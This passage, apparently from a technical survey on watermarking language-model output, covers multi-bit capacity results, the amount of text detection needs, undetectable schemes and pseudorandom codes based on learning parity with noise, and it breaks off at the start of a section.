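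ArcMark reaches this limit in the simplified case. At each step, the encoder combines the message with shared random numbers to get a point on a circle. A shared random permutation places every token in the vocabulary on the same circle. The encoder then favours tokens close to the point, as strongly as it can while keeping each token's probability, averaged over the random numbers, equal to the model's. Finding the best such rule is an optimal transport problem, which here means matching points to tokens so that the average distance between them is as small as possible. In the coin-flip case, the encoder picks the nearer of the two tokens. The decoder recomputes the permutations, works out where the points would have been for each possible message, and picks the message whose points lie closest to the tokens in the text.

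Gilani and colleagues tested ArcMark with messages of one to four bytes, or up to about 0.107 bits per token, in 300-token texts from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. ArcMark recovered the whole message at least about as often as BiMark, an earlier distortion-free scheme, and its lead grew with message length. The perplexity of its text, which measures how surprising the text is to a model, stayed close to that of unmarked text. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 3.89 for ArcMark with a four-byte message, 3.94 for unmarked text and 4.19 for BiMark.

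They also translated a random 10 to 30% of the sentences into French and back. With a three-byte message and 30% of the sentences translated, ArcMark still did better than BiMark did on untouched text. The result is encouraging, but the capacity theorem does not guarantee it. ArcMark computes its shared randomness from the key and the three preceding tokens, so changing a token also spoils the randomness for the next three.

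For a 64-bit identifier, computing time is a more immediate obstacle than capacity. ArcMark's decoder compares the text with every possible message. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit messages and about 18 billion billion possible 64-bit messages. Identifiers of that length need a code with a faster decoder, and high-rate pseudorandom codes are one candidate.

### Distortion under a single key

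ArcMark preserves the model's distribution on average over the shared randomness. In *SIMPLEMARK*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined ArcMark and BiMark under a single fixed key. They sent each of ten prompts to the model 10,000 times and recorded the next token. The best test on that one token could flag marked output more often than unmarked output by 46 to 57 percentage points for ArcMark and 51 to 65 points for BiMark.

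Kim and colleagues also proved that the capacity is zero if no combination of key and message changes any next-token distribution. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the text would have the same distribution whatever the message was. They conclude that embedding anything requires distortion. That is true for someone who holds the key, who must be able to detect a difference, but undetectable schemes show that an outsider may not be able to.

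The paper's own scheme, SimpleMark, limits the deviation at each token, for example to five percentage points, and shifts the distribution towards the message as far as that limit allows. Its main decoder recomputes the model's probabilities, so it needs the model and the prompt. The theory assumes that nobody edits the text.

### Models that see a block ahead

Diffusion language models don't write strictly from left to right. They begin with a block of blanks and fill it in over several steps, with probabilities for many positions available at once. Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, modelled the encoder as seeing all the distributions in a block before it writes any of it. This is the situation of the memory writer who knows every fault in advance, and the capacity has the form that Gelfand and Pinsker found:

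C = max [I(U;X) − I(U;S)],

where S is the next-token distribution and X the token. The watermark must also be covert, which here means that the difference between marked and unmarked text shrinks to zero as the block grows. Distortion-freeness would require it to be exactly zero.

For random fair choices between two tokens, Guo and colleagues found a method that carries 0.5 bits per token, compared with 0.279 for an encoder that can't look ahead. The method splits the vocabulary into two halves. Half the time, the two candidate tokens fall in different halves, and the encoder can choose which half to use. Otherwise, both fall in the same half and the position is stuck. The encoder knows which positions are stuck but the decoder doesn't, so this is the same problem as with the faulty chip.

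An experiment with the diffusion model LLaDA-8B embedded 0.375 bits per token, out of an entropy of about 0.5, with fewer than 10% of the bits wrong. The conditions were artificial. Each text had two blocks of eight tokens, the encoder chose among 20 candidate sequences per block, and the sampling temperature was between 2 and 8, far above the usual 1 or less. The computation grows exponentially with length. The decoder also had to know the joint distribution of codewords, tokens and model probabilities for each block, and a detector without the prompt would lack some of this information. Neither the theorem nor the experiment covers edits to the watermarked text.

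### What false alarms cost

A detector must also avoid finding messages in text that people wrote. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) added this requirement to the capacity problem in *Distributional Information Embedding*. In their setup, the encoder knows the distribution of the text, and the decoder receives the text and a shared random sequence. They found that, for long texts whose tokens are independent draws from one distribution, a distortion-free watermark can carry as many message bits as the text has bits of entropy.

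Their construction uses the fact that a long text of T tokens is almost always one of about 2^(TH) typical texts, each about equally likely, where H is the entropy per token. The designer generates the same number of random sequences and makes a square table with a row for each text and a column for each sequence. Every message number appears once in each row and once in each column. The encoder finds its message in the column for the shared sequence and writes the text for that row. The decoder reads the message from the entry in that text's row and the shared sequence's column. All typical texts are equally likely when averaged over the columns, so the watermark is distortion-free.

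The designer limits the false-alarm probability to α by using only a fraction α of the message numbers and treating the rest as "no watermark". This shortens the message by log₂(1/α) bits. In the example with 234 bits of entropy, a false-alarm probability of 2^(−40) would leave about 194 bits for the message.

This result does not necessarily contradict the 0.279 bits that Gilani and colleagues found for text with one bit of entropy per token, because the assumptions differ. Whoever draws up the table must know the text's distribution, so the decoder in effect knows it too. In ArcMark's model, the distribution changes at every step and the decoder never learns it. Neither theorem covers edited text.

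For a text of fixed length, there is a simple bound on how often decoding can succeed. Take any text x. A person might have written it, so the detector may flag it under at most a share α of the keys. If there are m possible messages, the detector has to divide those keys among them, which leaves each message an average share of α/m. When the encoder embeds a particular message, the chance that x comes out and decodes correctly is at most the share for that message. It is also at most P(x), the probability that the model writes x at all. Adding up over all texts, the lowest possible error probability for a distortion-free watermark is

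1 − Σ min(α/m, P(x)).

A text x contributes its full probability P(x) only if P(x) is at most α/m, where α is the false-alarm probability and m is the number of possible messages. For a b-bit message and α = 2^(−λ), the text therefore needs at least b + λ bits of empirical entropy. For example, a 64-bit identifier with λ = 40 needs 104 bits.

The model described earlier refuses half the time in fixed words and otherwise writes one of 2^200 equally likely stories. Each story has 201 bits of empirical entropy, enough to carry the identifier, but the refusal has only one bit, so the best possible error probability is one half. A 170-bit message raises the threshold to 210 bits, more than any of the model's outputs has, so even an optimal scheme would fail more than 99.9% of the time.

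He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, extended the analysis to text whose tokens depend on one another. If the text's statistics stay stable over time, the limit on message bits per token in long texts is the entropy rate, the average new entropy each token adds. They also calculated how much a designer could gain by allowing some distortion. They assume the encoder has the distribution of the whole text in advance, and they don't model editing.

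The 2025 framework included a scheme for short texts that was supposed to reach the fixed-length bound. Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, showed that it falls short because its decoder is too restrictive, and gave two schemes that do reach the bound. In both, each key is in effect a list that labels every possible output with a message or "no watermark". One scheme needs only the lists in which every message appears exactly once, plus a list that labels every output "no watermark", which makes seven keys for three outputs and two messages. The other is conceptually simpler but needs more keys.

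These schemes establish what is possible, but they would be hard to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and only two messages, even the smaller set of keys contains 2.5 billion for a single token. The encoder knows the output distribution, the decoder needs only the output and the key, and nobody changes the output before decoding.

*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for the amount of text needed to identify one user among N. Its decoder uses the model's distribution and every user's key. It names a user only if the text has more than log₂(N/δ) bits of empirical entropy, which keeps the chance of accusing any particular innocent user below δ/N. For a billion users and δ of one in a million, the threshold is about 50 bits, or 106 of the p = 0.1 choices. The decoder needs the text in its original alignment, and the paper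 leaves the case of edited text open. The paper also shows that, for watermarks that slightly shift every token's probabilities, some texts are long enough to prove that a machine wrote them but too short to identify the user.

### Choosing the shared randomness

In these theorems, the designer may choose the distribution of the shared random sequence. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* that, for zero-bit watermarks, optimising this distribution doesn't lower the best achievable error. A fixed source of continuous random numbers achieves the same error, and a fixed discrete source does so under certain conditions.

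Optimising the randomness makes the detector simpler, because one deterministic detector then works for every model. With fixed randomness, the optimal detector needs the model's distribution and, if the source is discrete, may also have to make random decisions. However, the optimised random sequence must follow a distribution that suits the particular text distribution, and the detector has to receive that sequence. The theorem assumes that the generator and the detector both have it, but a practical detector would have to compute it from the key and the text. He and colleagues note that their optimal designs work on whole sequences and would need adapting before a model could use them token by token. They also don't model editing.

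### When the decoder has the model and the prompt

Steganography shows how many bits a token can carry when the decoder knows the model, the prompt and the key. In the method of Yan and Murawaki, the sender treats the whole message as one large number in a range from 0 to 2^l, where l is its length in bits. At each step, the sender divides the current range in proportion to the token probabilities, writes the token whose part contains the number, and keeps only that part. The sender also uses the key to rotate the number randomly within the range at every step, which supplies fresh randomness. The receiver runs the same model on the same prompt, retraces the shrinking ranges and undoes the rotations. A token with probability 1/8 cuts the range to an eighth of its size and so conveys three bits, which equals its empirical entropy.

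With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the method embedded 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98% of the entropy. A 128-bit message therefore takes about 22 tokens. Other methods that preserve the distribution exactly embedded between 2.31 and 5.74 bits per token in the same test. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) explains that some older methods lose capacity because they try to decode each token separately, and embed less or nothing when several messages would lead to the same token. Its method instead keeps a list of up to about a million candidate messages and uses later tokens to eliminate the wrong ones, which also brings the rate close to the entropy.

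Models tuned to follow instructions have much lower entropy than GPT-2, which has almost six bits per token. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured 0.26 bits per token at the start of some tuned models' answers. At that rate, even a perfect method would need about 490 tokens to carry the same 128-bit message.

Both steganographic methods require the receiver to reproduce the sender's probabilities at every step, and those probabilities depend on the prompt and all the preceding tokens. A provenance detector usually doesn't have the prompt. An operator that stored every prompt could try them all, but if it also stored the answers, it would have little need for a watermark. The text may also have been edited. If a user changes one word near the beginning, the detector computes the wrong probabilities from that point on, and the message is usually lost.

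## Detection theorems: how much text a yes-or-no watermark needs

Detecting whether text contains a watermark can take less text than reading an identifier from the watermark. The amount needed depends on how often the operator will tolerate false alarms, in which the detector flags text written without the key, and misses, in which it fails to flag watermarked text.

### Counting matches

Suppose a text consists of n binary choices and the detector knows the seed bit for each one. Each choice matches its seed bit with probability 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.5 + δ in marked text. The detector outputs yes if the number of matches reaches a threshold.

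For unmarked text, the count averages n/2 with a standard deviation of √n/2. A normally distributed count exceeds its average by 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million times, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires a threshold of n/2 + 4.75√n/2. For marked text, the count averages n/2 + δn, and it falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below that average 5% of the time. To keep misses to 5%, the threshold must be at least that far below the marked average:

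δn ≥ 4.75 √n/2 + 1.645 √(n(1/4 − δ²)).

Solving for n gives

n ≥ [(4.75/2 + 1.645 √(1/4 − δ²)) / δ]².

If marked text matches the seed 60% of the time, δ is 0.1 and the detector needs about 1,013 choices. At that length, unmarked text averages 507 matches, marked text averages 608, and the threshold is 582.

The required length grows with 1/δ², so an agreement rate of 51% would take about 102,000 choices. Stricter error rates increase the length much less. Lowering the false-alarm rate from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the requirement at 60% agreement only to about 1,870 choices.

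If the start of a marked passage is unknown, a detector has to test many possibilities, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. The 2023 detector of Christ and colleagues tests up to L³ combinations of boundaries in a text of L symbols, or a billion when L is 1,000. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at one in a million across a billion tests requires a rate of 10^(−15) per test. In the 60% example, this takes about 2,300 choices.

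### Choosing a better score

Counting matches wastes information because a seed bit is a coarse random number. Christ and colleagues instead use a number u between 0 and 1, and emit a 1 if u is at most p, the model's probability of a 1. The detector adds ln(1/u) for each 1 in the text and ln(1/(1 − u)) for each 0. In unmarked text, each term has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, the average rises by the entropy of the choice, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

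At p = 0.1, the seed-bit rule gives 60% agreement and the entropy is 0.325 nats. This detector then needs about 470 choices instead of 1,013. But the chance variation in the total still grows with √n, so the required length is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the entropy per choice.

Christ and colleagues prove a detection guarantee that contains the same square root. Their detector almost always recognises an unaltered passage of L binary symbols if its empirical entropy is at least (8/ln 2)λ√L bits, where λ is the security parameter. With λ = 40, even a text made entirely of fair coin flips must be about 213,000 symbols long to meet this condition. The constants come from a proof and are probably far from the best possible. Christ and colleagues leave open whether a sound and efficient scheme could avoid the factor √L.

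In *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) worked out which detection score gives the fewest misses for the Gumbel-max scheme. In unmarked text, each token's random value r is uniform whatever the next-token distribution was, so the detector can set its false-alarm rate without the prompt. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the miss rate in long texts of n tokens falls at least as fast as e^(−Rn), where R depends on the score, and the best score has the largest R.

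R depends on next-token distributions that the detector doesn't know. Li and colleagues therefore calculate it for the worst distribution in which no token has a probability above 1 − Δ. Without such a limit, R would be zero, since a model that is certain of every token leaves no signal. For Δ up to 1/2, the worst case has two candidates with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ. A chosen token with random value r is then

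r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + r^((1−Δ)/Δ)

times as likely in marked text as in unmarked text, and the best score is the logarithm of this ratio. The ratio never exceeds 2, but Aaronson's score, −ln(1 − r), grows without limit as r approaches 1. It gives too much weight to very high values, which also occur by luck in unmarked text.

The analysis allows each token to have a different distribution but assumes that the random values are independent from token to token. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) points out that this isn't strictly true, because the generator computes the values from the text itself. The paper also questions whether a score designed for the worst case is close to optimal for a particular text, and proposes a test that adapts better to the actual distributions.

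Near-certain tokens are common. Li and colleagues recorded almost 5,000 next-token distributions from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, and the top token had a probability above 0.99 in about 30% of them. If only 70% of the tokens satisfy the limit, the guaranteed R falls to 70% of its value, and the detector needs about 1.4 times as much text.

### The shortest text that any detector could use

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, let the designer choose the watermark and the detector together. The lowest possible miss rate for a distortion-free watermark is the multi-bit bound with only one possible message, which simplifies to

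Σ max(P(x) − α, 0),

where P(x) is the probability that the model writes the text x and α is the false-alarm rate. At a rate of one in a million, a text needs about 20 bits of empirical entropy for reliable detection.

The detector that reaches this limit has the key, the model and the prompt. It regenerates the answer from the same pseudorandom numbers and reports a watermark only if the result is identical to the text it was given. If the text's probability is above α, the detector must sometimes report no watermark even when the two match, to limit false alarms. This is the most sensitive test possible for unedited text, but it fails if even one word is changed.

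The table compares this limit with the two practical scores for binary choices, at a false-alarm rate of one in a million and a miss rate of 5%.

| Test | Choices needed at p = 0.1 | Choices needed at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed bit, count of matches | 1,013 | about 102,000 |
| Fine random number, sum of logarithms | about 470 | about 14,000 |
| Best possible test, with model and prompt | 66 | about 470 |

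The entropy per choice is about six times lower in the last column. The best test needs seven times as much text there, the logarithmic score 30 times as much, and the match count 100 times as much.

Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this for tokens drawn independently from one distribution with a low entropy of h nats per token. The number of tokens needed for a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β is proportional to

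(ln(1/h)/h) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)),

apart from a factor that depends on the size of the vocabulary. Earlier schemes needed a number proportional to 1/h². The factor 1/h reflects the need for a certain total amount of entropy. The extra logarithm allows for texts in which nothing unlikely happens. At p = 0.01, for example, a text of 300 choices has a 5% chance of containing no unlikely symbol at all, and its empirical entropy is then only about four bits.

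A detector can achieve the same rate without the model or the prompt. Suppose each key flags a random one-millionth of all possible texts, and the model has a million equally likely answers to a prompt. The chance that none of them is flagged is 1/e, or about 37%, in which case the operator has no detectable answer to give. With three million answers, the chance is only about 5%. Not knowing the prompt therefore raises the entropy needed by less than two bits in this case. But the proof shows only that a suitable watermark exists. To use it, the operator would have to work with the probabilities of all complete answers before writing the first token.

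In a test with Llama2-7B-chat at a false-alarm rate of 2%, the optimal scheme of Huang and colleagues needed an average of 15 tokens at temperature 1. Gumbel-max needed 93, and the binary scheme of Christ and colleagues needed 386. At temperature 0.3, the optimal scheme needed about 60 tokens and Gumbel-max 890. The optimal detector had the model and the prompt, which the others did not, so the gap mostly reflects that extra information. At temperature zero, no distortion-free scheme can work, but the green-list scheme, which changes the probabilities, needed 65 tokens.

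Real tokens depend on the ones before them, and fewer results on how much text detection needs cover that case. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved a lower bound on the sum of the two error rates that doesn't require independence. The bound rises as the text's "watermark potential", which is one minus the average probability of its tokens, falls. They note that the bound isn't tight and can be uninformative for some models.

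### How much distortion helps

He, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretically Grounded Framework for LLM Watermarking*, extended the minimum miss rate to watermarks that may change the distribution of the text. If ε limits the total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test on one answer could have in telling marked from unmarked text, the lowest miss rate is

max(Σ max(P(x) − α, 0) − ε, 0),

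as long as the less likely texts have room to absorb the shifted probability. The theorem applies to the distribution of whole answers, so tokens may depend on one another in any way. It assumes that nobody edits the text and that the detector recovers the shared randomness exactly.

For the earlier model that refuses half the time in fixed words, the lowest miss rate is about 50% without distortion and 40% with ε = 0.1. The operator achieves the lower rate by making the model refuse only 40% of the time. The refusals themselves still carry no watermark signal, and an operator may not want to make them rarer.

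He and colleagues also built a practical scheme, DAWA, that works token by token. Its detector runs a smaller language model on the text to estimate the original probabilities without the prompt. On 200-token answers written by Llama2-13B, it caught 99.7% of watermarked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 99.1% for Gumbel-max.

### The entropy that undetectability requires

An undetectable watermark also has to leave predictable answers unmarked. Christ and colleagues proved that if a sound scheme often marks answers with t bits of empirical entropy or less, an adversary can detect the watermark with about exp(t) requests and similar computing time.

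An operator facing an adversary who can make a billion requests therefore has to leave nearly all answers below roughly 25 or 30 bits unmarked. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured 0.26 bits per token at the start of some tuned models' answers, and at that rate an answer needs over 100 tokens to exceed 30 bits.

A high average entropy doesn't remove this limit. Christ and colleagues give a more extreme example than the refusing model. Their model gives an empty answer with probability 1 − ε and otherwise writes a uniformly random string of b/ε bits, so its entropy is greater than b. For ε = 0.01 and b = 100, it has over 100 bits of entropy, but 99% of its answers are empty. A sound detector can't flag an empty answer, and an undetectable scheme can't make empty answers noticeably rarer. So a sound and undetectable scheme can mark at most about 1% of the answers, however large b is.

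### Watermark design as constrained optimisation

Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, treat watermark design as an optimisation problem. At each step, the generator and the detector share a random value s. The designer chooses a score f(x, s) for every token x, and the generator favours tokens with high scores. The designer tries to make the average score of marked text exceed that of unmarked text by as much as possible, while keeping each token's original probability when averaged over s.

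Allowing some distortion leads to other familiar schemes. Kim and colleagues show that the best solution for SimpleMark, which limits the distortion at each token, preserves the relative probabilities within the favoured group of tokens and within the remaining group. The green-list boost does the same, but it multiplies the favoured group's odds by a fixed factor, so its distortion varies from token to token.

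| Scheme | Constraint on the text | Score | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Fixed boost to the odds of green tokens | 1 for green, 0 for red | Key |
| Gumbel-max | No distortion on average over keys | Based on the chosen token's random value | Key |
| SimplexWater | No distortion on average, unless the operator adds some | 0 or 1, from an error-correcting code | Key |
| HeavyWater | No distortion on average, unless the operator adds some | Random, with occasional very large values | Key |
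| SimpleMark | Fixed limit on distortion per token | Likelihood of each message | Key, model and prompt |
| Optimal test of Huang and colleagues | No distortion | 1 only for an exact copy of the answer | Key, model and prompt |

### Low-entropy text

Many tokens in code and factual answers are nearly certain. Tsur and colleagues therefore optimise for the worst distribution whose top token has a probability of at most q, where q is at least 1/2. In routine tasks, the top token had a probability of at least 1/2 in over 90% of the distributions they measured in Llama and Mistral models.

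If scores can only be 0 or 1 and the vocabulary has m tokens, they prove that the gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked text can't exceed

m(1 − q) / (2(m − 1)).

With two tokens and q = 0.9, the bound on the gap is 0.1, which the seed-bit rule achieves. With a large vocabulary, the bound falls to about 0.05, because the detector cannot distinguish two tokens with the same score. Each token's scores across the possible seeds form a binary codeword, and in any large set of binary codewords, some pair differs in at most about half of its positions. SimplexWater assigns scores with a simplex code, whose codewords are as far apart as possible, so it reaches the bound. At a gap of 0.05, a detector with the error rates of the first example would need about 4,100 tokens.

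HeavyWater avoids this bound by drawing its scores at random from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are fairly common. The generator must emit a token with probability 0.1 a tenth of the time, and it does best to emit it when the token's score exceeds the alternative's by the most. A heavy tail makes those differences larger. With scores from a Gumbel distribution, the method approaches Gumbel-max as the number of possible values of s grows.

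Tsur and colleagues tested both schemes on financial questions and code completion with three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. On the questions, with Llama2-7B, both schemes needed fewer tokens than the other schemes to reach a false-alarm probability of one in a thousand. On code, replacing the green-list rule with theirs, without changing how the shared randomness was computed, strengthened detection by up to 250%, measured by the logarithm of the false-alarm probability.

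The schemes achieve these gains without distorting the text on average over s, though the operator can get a stronger signal by allowing distortion. They don't provide undetectability, and the theory assumes perfect shared randomness and a detector that only averages scores. HeavyWater's false-alarm probabilities rely on a normal approximation, which Tsur and colleagues found accurate at 300 tokens. With heavy-tailed scores, the approximation would need separate checking at false-alarm rates as low as one in a million.

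*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) presents a watermarking scheme for low-entropy text that is undetectable and survives editing. Earlier schemes with both properties generally need many tokens whose empirical entropy is on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The new scheme needs only one bit in a constant fraction of the tokens, however large the vocabulary is.

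The operator hides a pseudorandom codeword in the text, one bit per token. A keyed hash function assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the generator draws two candidates from the model's distribution. If their hash bits differ, it emits the candidate that matches the next bit of the codeword. If their hash bits are the same, it emits one of the two at random. Because the codeword looks like coin flips, the emitted token looks like an ordinary draw from the model.

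A token with at least one bit of empirical entropy has a probability of at most 1/2, so the two candidates differ at least half the time. When they differ, their hash bits differ half the time, so the generator can choose the right bit in at least a quarter of cases. In the rest, it is right half the time by chance, which makes the overall match rate at least 5/8. If only a fifth of the tokens have that much entropy and the others match by chance, the guaranteed rate is 52.5%. At that rate, even a detector that had the codeword and only had to count matches would need about 16,000 tokens to achieve the error rates of the first example.

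All the tokens in a block of text share the same hash function, so deleting one doesn't match every later token with the wrong function. But the function may happen to assign the same bit to most of the tokens that matter, which makes the watermark in that block unreadable. The text needs enough blocks for some of them to avoid this problem.

The scheme by Mazor and colleagues requires little entropy, but in exchange its guarantees against editing are weaker. Their main theorem covers replacements of fewer than half of the tokens, at random positions, where each replacement depends only on the token it replaces. For random deletions, they assume that errors in the codeword behave like independent coin flips, which they consider unrealistic for natural language. Under a newer and less tested assumption about codes, the scheme also tolerates edits chosen by an adversary, but only to a very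 small share of the tokens. If a tenth of the tokens have one bit of entropy, that share is on the order of one in 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

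## Constructions that are undetectable and survive random word changes

The first undetectable watermark is fragile because its random-looking numbers come from the text itself, so editing the text also scrambles the numbers. Pseudorandom codes take the numbers from a secret structure instead. With them, a detector can in principle recognise watermarked text even after someone replaces most of the words at random, but it may need an enormous amount of text.

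### Redrawing whole answers

Christ and colleagues begin with a scheme that is too slow to use but easy to understand. A keyed pseudorandom function turns any text into b random-looking bits. The program generates complete answers until it finds one for which all b bits are zero. The detector applies the same function and flags a text if all b bits are zero, so it flags a text written without the key with probability 2^(−b).

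Nobody without the key can notice the redrawing as long as the function never receives the same text twice, because each answer then appears to pass or fail at random, regardless of its content. To prevent repeats, the program redraws only answers with more than 6λ bits of empirical entropy, where λ is the security parameter, and releases all others unchanged.

The entropy this scheme needs doesn't grow with the length of the answer. But for a false-alarm rate of one in a million, b must be 20, so the program has to write about a million answers for each marked one it releases. The mark also disappears if anyone changes a comma, because the function's output for the new text is unrelated to its output for the old one.

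### Using an answer's opening as its label

Marking an answer symbol by symbol as the program writes it is much faster, but each answer then needs a fresh sequence of random-looking numbers that the detector can recompute. The operator could number the answers and compute each sequence from the answer's number, but the detector would have to try every number used so far. The operator could instead compute each sequence from a random label, but the label would have to appear in the text, and adding it would change the text.

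Christ and colleagues use the opening of the answer as its label. Their program works on binary symbols, as follows:

1. It samples normally and keeps a running total of the empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ bits, it stores the text so far as the label r.
3. At each later position i, it applies the keyed function to r and i to get a number between 0 and 1, and uses that number to choose the symbol by the threshold rule described earlier.

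The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every position. For each candidate, it recomputes the numbers and adds up the logarithmic scores of the n symbols that follow. In unmarked text, the total averages n with a standard deviation of √n. The detector outputs yes if the total exceeds n + λ√n, which at λ = 20 is 20 standard deviations above the average.

Two answers use the same numbers only if they have the same opening. An opening with λ bits of empirical entropy has a probability of 2^(−λ), so two answers almost never share one when λ is large. But at λ = 20, a user who sends the same prompt about 1,200 times has an even chance of getting two answers with the same opening, and those answers will be identical throughout. The scheme therefore needs a larger λ to stay secret, but the amount of text it needs grows with λ².

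This version works only if the detector has the text from the start of the answer. In a second version, the program starts a new label whenever the text contains enough new entropy, so that each block supplies the label for the next. A detector can then recognise a passage from the middle of an answer. The proof requires a stretch of L symbols to have at least (8/ln 2)λ√L bits of empirical entropy. A stretch of L fair coin flips has L bits, so L must be at least (8λ/ln 2)², which is about 53,000 symbols at λ = 20. The first version needs half as much entropy for a given length, so about 13,300 coin flips are enough.

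If the model chose every token at random from its whole vocabulary, and each token became 17 binary symbols, the guarantee would start at 53,000 symbols, or about 3,100 tokens. Real text has far less entropy per symbol. At one bit of entropy per token, the guarantee starts at about 900,000 tokens.

Much of this length comes from the proof, which for the first version makes misses as rare as e^(−λ²/2), or about one in 10^87 at λ = 20. An operator who accepted a 5% miss rate could keep the same threshold and detect the mark in about 1,000 coin flips, or roughly 17,000 tokens with one bit of entropy each.

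### Why hashing recent text makes a watermark fragile

Changing one symbol in a block breaks the mark in the next block, so shorter blocks would survive more editing, but they would also repeat more often.

Christ and Gunn show this trade-off with a simple code. The encoder draws ℓ random bits, then computes each later bit by applying a keyed function to the ℓ bits before it. Someone with the key can count how many later bits match the function's output, which is all of them in a codeword and about half in an unrelated string.

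An agreement gives information about the code only if the ℓ preceding bits are all unchanged, so random edits destroy most of the signal unless they change fewer than about one bit in ℓ. A smaller ℓ tolerates more changes, but two codewords that begin with the same ℓ bits are identical throughout, and such a pair becomes likely after about 2^(ℓ/2) codewords.

| Bits hashed (ℓ) | Windows left intact if a tenth of the bits change | Codewords before two are likely to begin alike |
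|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 32 |
| 20 | 12% | about 1,000 |
| 40 | 1.5% | about 1 million |
| 80 | 0.02% | about 1 trillion |

A popular chatbot writes a million answers quickly, so ℓ = 40 would be too small. Yet even at ℓ = 40, detecting the watermark after this much editing would take thousands of times as much text as in an unedited answer, because the required length grows as the inverse square of the signal. If the watermark must survive a fixed rate of errors, ℓ must also stay fixed, so a fixed number of answers is enough to expose the watermark.

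The schemes of Aaronson and of Kirchenbauer and colleagues also hash recent text, so they have the same trade-off. To avoid it, the operator needs codewords that share a structure that depends only on the key.

### What a pseudorandom code must do

A pseudorandom code consists of an algorithm that generates keys, an encoder that turns a message into a string of n symbols, and a decoder that returns either a message or the verdict "no message". Christ and Gunn define it by three conditions, each of which may fail only with negligible probability or advantage:

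- **Robustness.** For every message m, if x is an encoding of m and E(x) is what the channel makes of it, then the decoder returns m when given E(x).
- **Soundness.** For every fixed string, the decoder returns "no message". The probability here is over the choice of key.
- **Pseudorandomness.** No efficient program A without the key can tell the encoder from a source U that gives a fresh random string at each request: |Pr[A outputs 1 with the encoder] − Pr[A outputs 1 with U]| ≤ negl(λ).

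For a yes-or-no watermark, a zero-bit code with a single possible message is enough.

Robustness and pseudorandomness are each easy to achieve alone. A standard way to encrypt a message so that it looks random is to pick a random string r, then send r along with the message masked by bits that a keyed function computes from r. But if one bit of r changes in transit, the receiver computes the wrong mask. The sender could protect the encrypted message with an ordinary error-correcting code, such as one that repeats every bit three times, but then anyone could see the repetition. A pseudorandom code must contain the redundancy that error correction needs while hiding it from everyone without the key.

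### Learning parity with noise

Christ and Gunn base the hidden structure on a problem called learning parity with noise. The parity of a set of bits is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. Take a secret string s of g bits and a random table G with n rows and g columns of zeros and ones. Each row picks out some of the secret bits, and the parity of those bits gives one bit of output. A noise string e then flips each output bit with a fixed probability η, which is below 1/2. In symbols, the output is

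Gs ⊕ e,

where ⊕ adds bits and keeps only the parity.

Without the noise, anyone with the table could solve for s from slightly more than g output bits by combining equations to eliminate the unknowns. With noise, combining equations also combines their errors. If each equation is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of ten equations is wrong about 45% of the time and is little help in finding s. The assumption is that no efficient program can distinguish Gs ⊕ e from coin flips, even if it has G.

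An encoder could therefore pick a fresh s and a fresh e for every codeword and output Gs ⊕ e. All the codewords would share the structure of G, but nobody could see it. The assumption covers even programs that have G, so a detector that has only G couldn't see it either. The detector needs a further secret about G that makes its codewords easy to recognise.

### Sparse parity checks as the secret

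The secret is a list of small sets of positions on which every noiseless codeword has even parity. The operator generates the key in an order that makes this possible:

1. Choose r secret checks, each of which is a random set of t out of the n positions.
2. Choose G at random from the tables whose columns all have even parity on every check. Adding such columns together preserves this property, so every string Gs has it too.
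3. Choose a random string z of n bits, called the pad.

To encode, the program draws a fresh secret s and fresh noise e, and outputs Gs ⊕ e ⊕ z. To detect, the key-holder adds z again to cancel it, then counts how many parity checks are even. About half the checks are even in an unrelated text, compared with all of them in a codeword without noise.

Suppose one check consists of positions 3, 17 and 42. If an error flips position 17, the check becomes odd. If another error flips position 42, it becomes even again. So a check comes out even whenever it contains an even number of errors. Let c be the correlation of a symbol with the original codeword, which is the probability that the symbol is right minus the probability that it is wrong. When errors fall at random, a check is even with probability

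(1 + c^t)/2.

Each check draws its positions at random, so the detector's success depends on the share of wrong symbols and hardly at all on where they are. Changing every symbol in one paragraph does no more damage than spreading the same number of changes over the whole codeword.

The pad z makes the code sound. Without it, a text consisting only of zeros would pass every check under every key. When the detector adds z, any fixed text becomes a random string, so the number of even checks behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

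The pad also keeps the errors independent of the checks. The errors that the model and the editor introduce can depend on the text, so they could in principle be correlated with particular checks. But the random pad makes each codeword, taken by itself, independent of the checks, so errors that depend only on that codeword are independent of them too.

This argument is harder to make for a long answer with several codewords, because the codewords together contain information about the checks, and the errors in one codeword may depend on the codewords before it. Christ and Gunn overlooked this in an earlier version of their paper, so their robustness proof was incorrect. They fixed the proof by masking each codeword with a one-time pad before embedding it.

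### How many symbols a check needs

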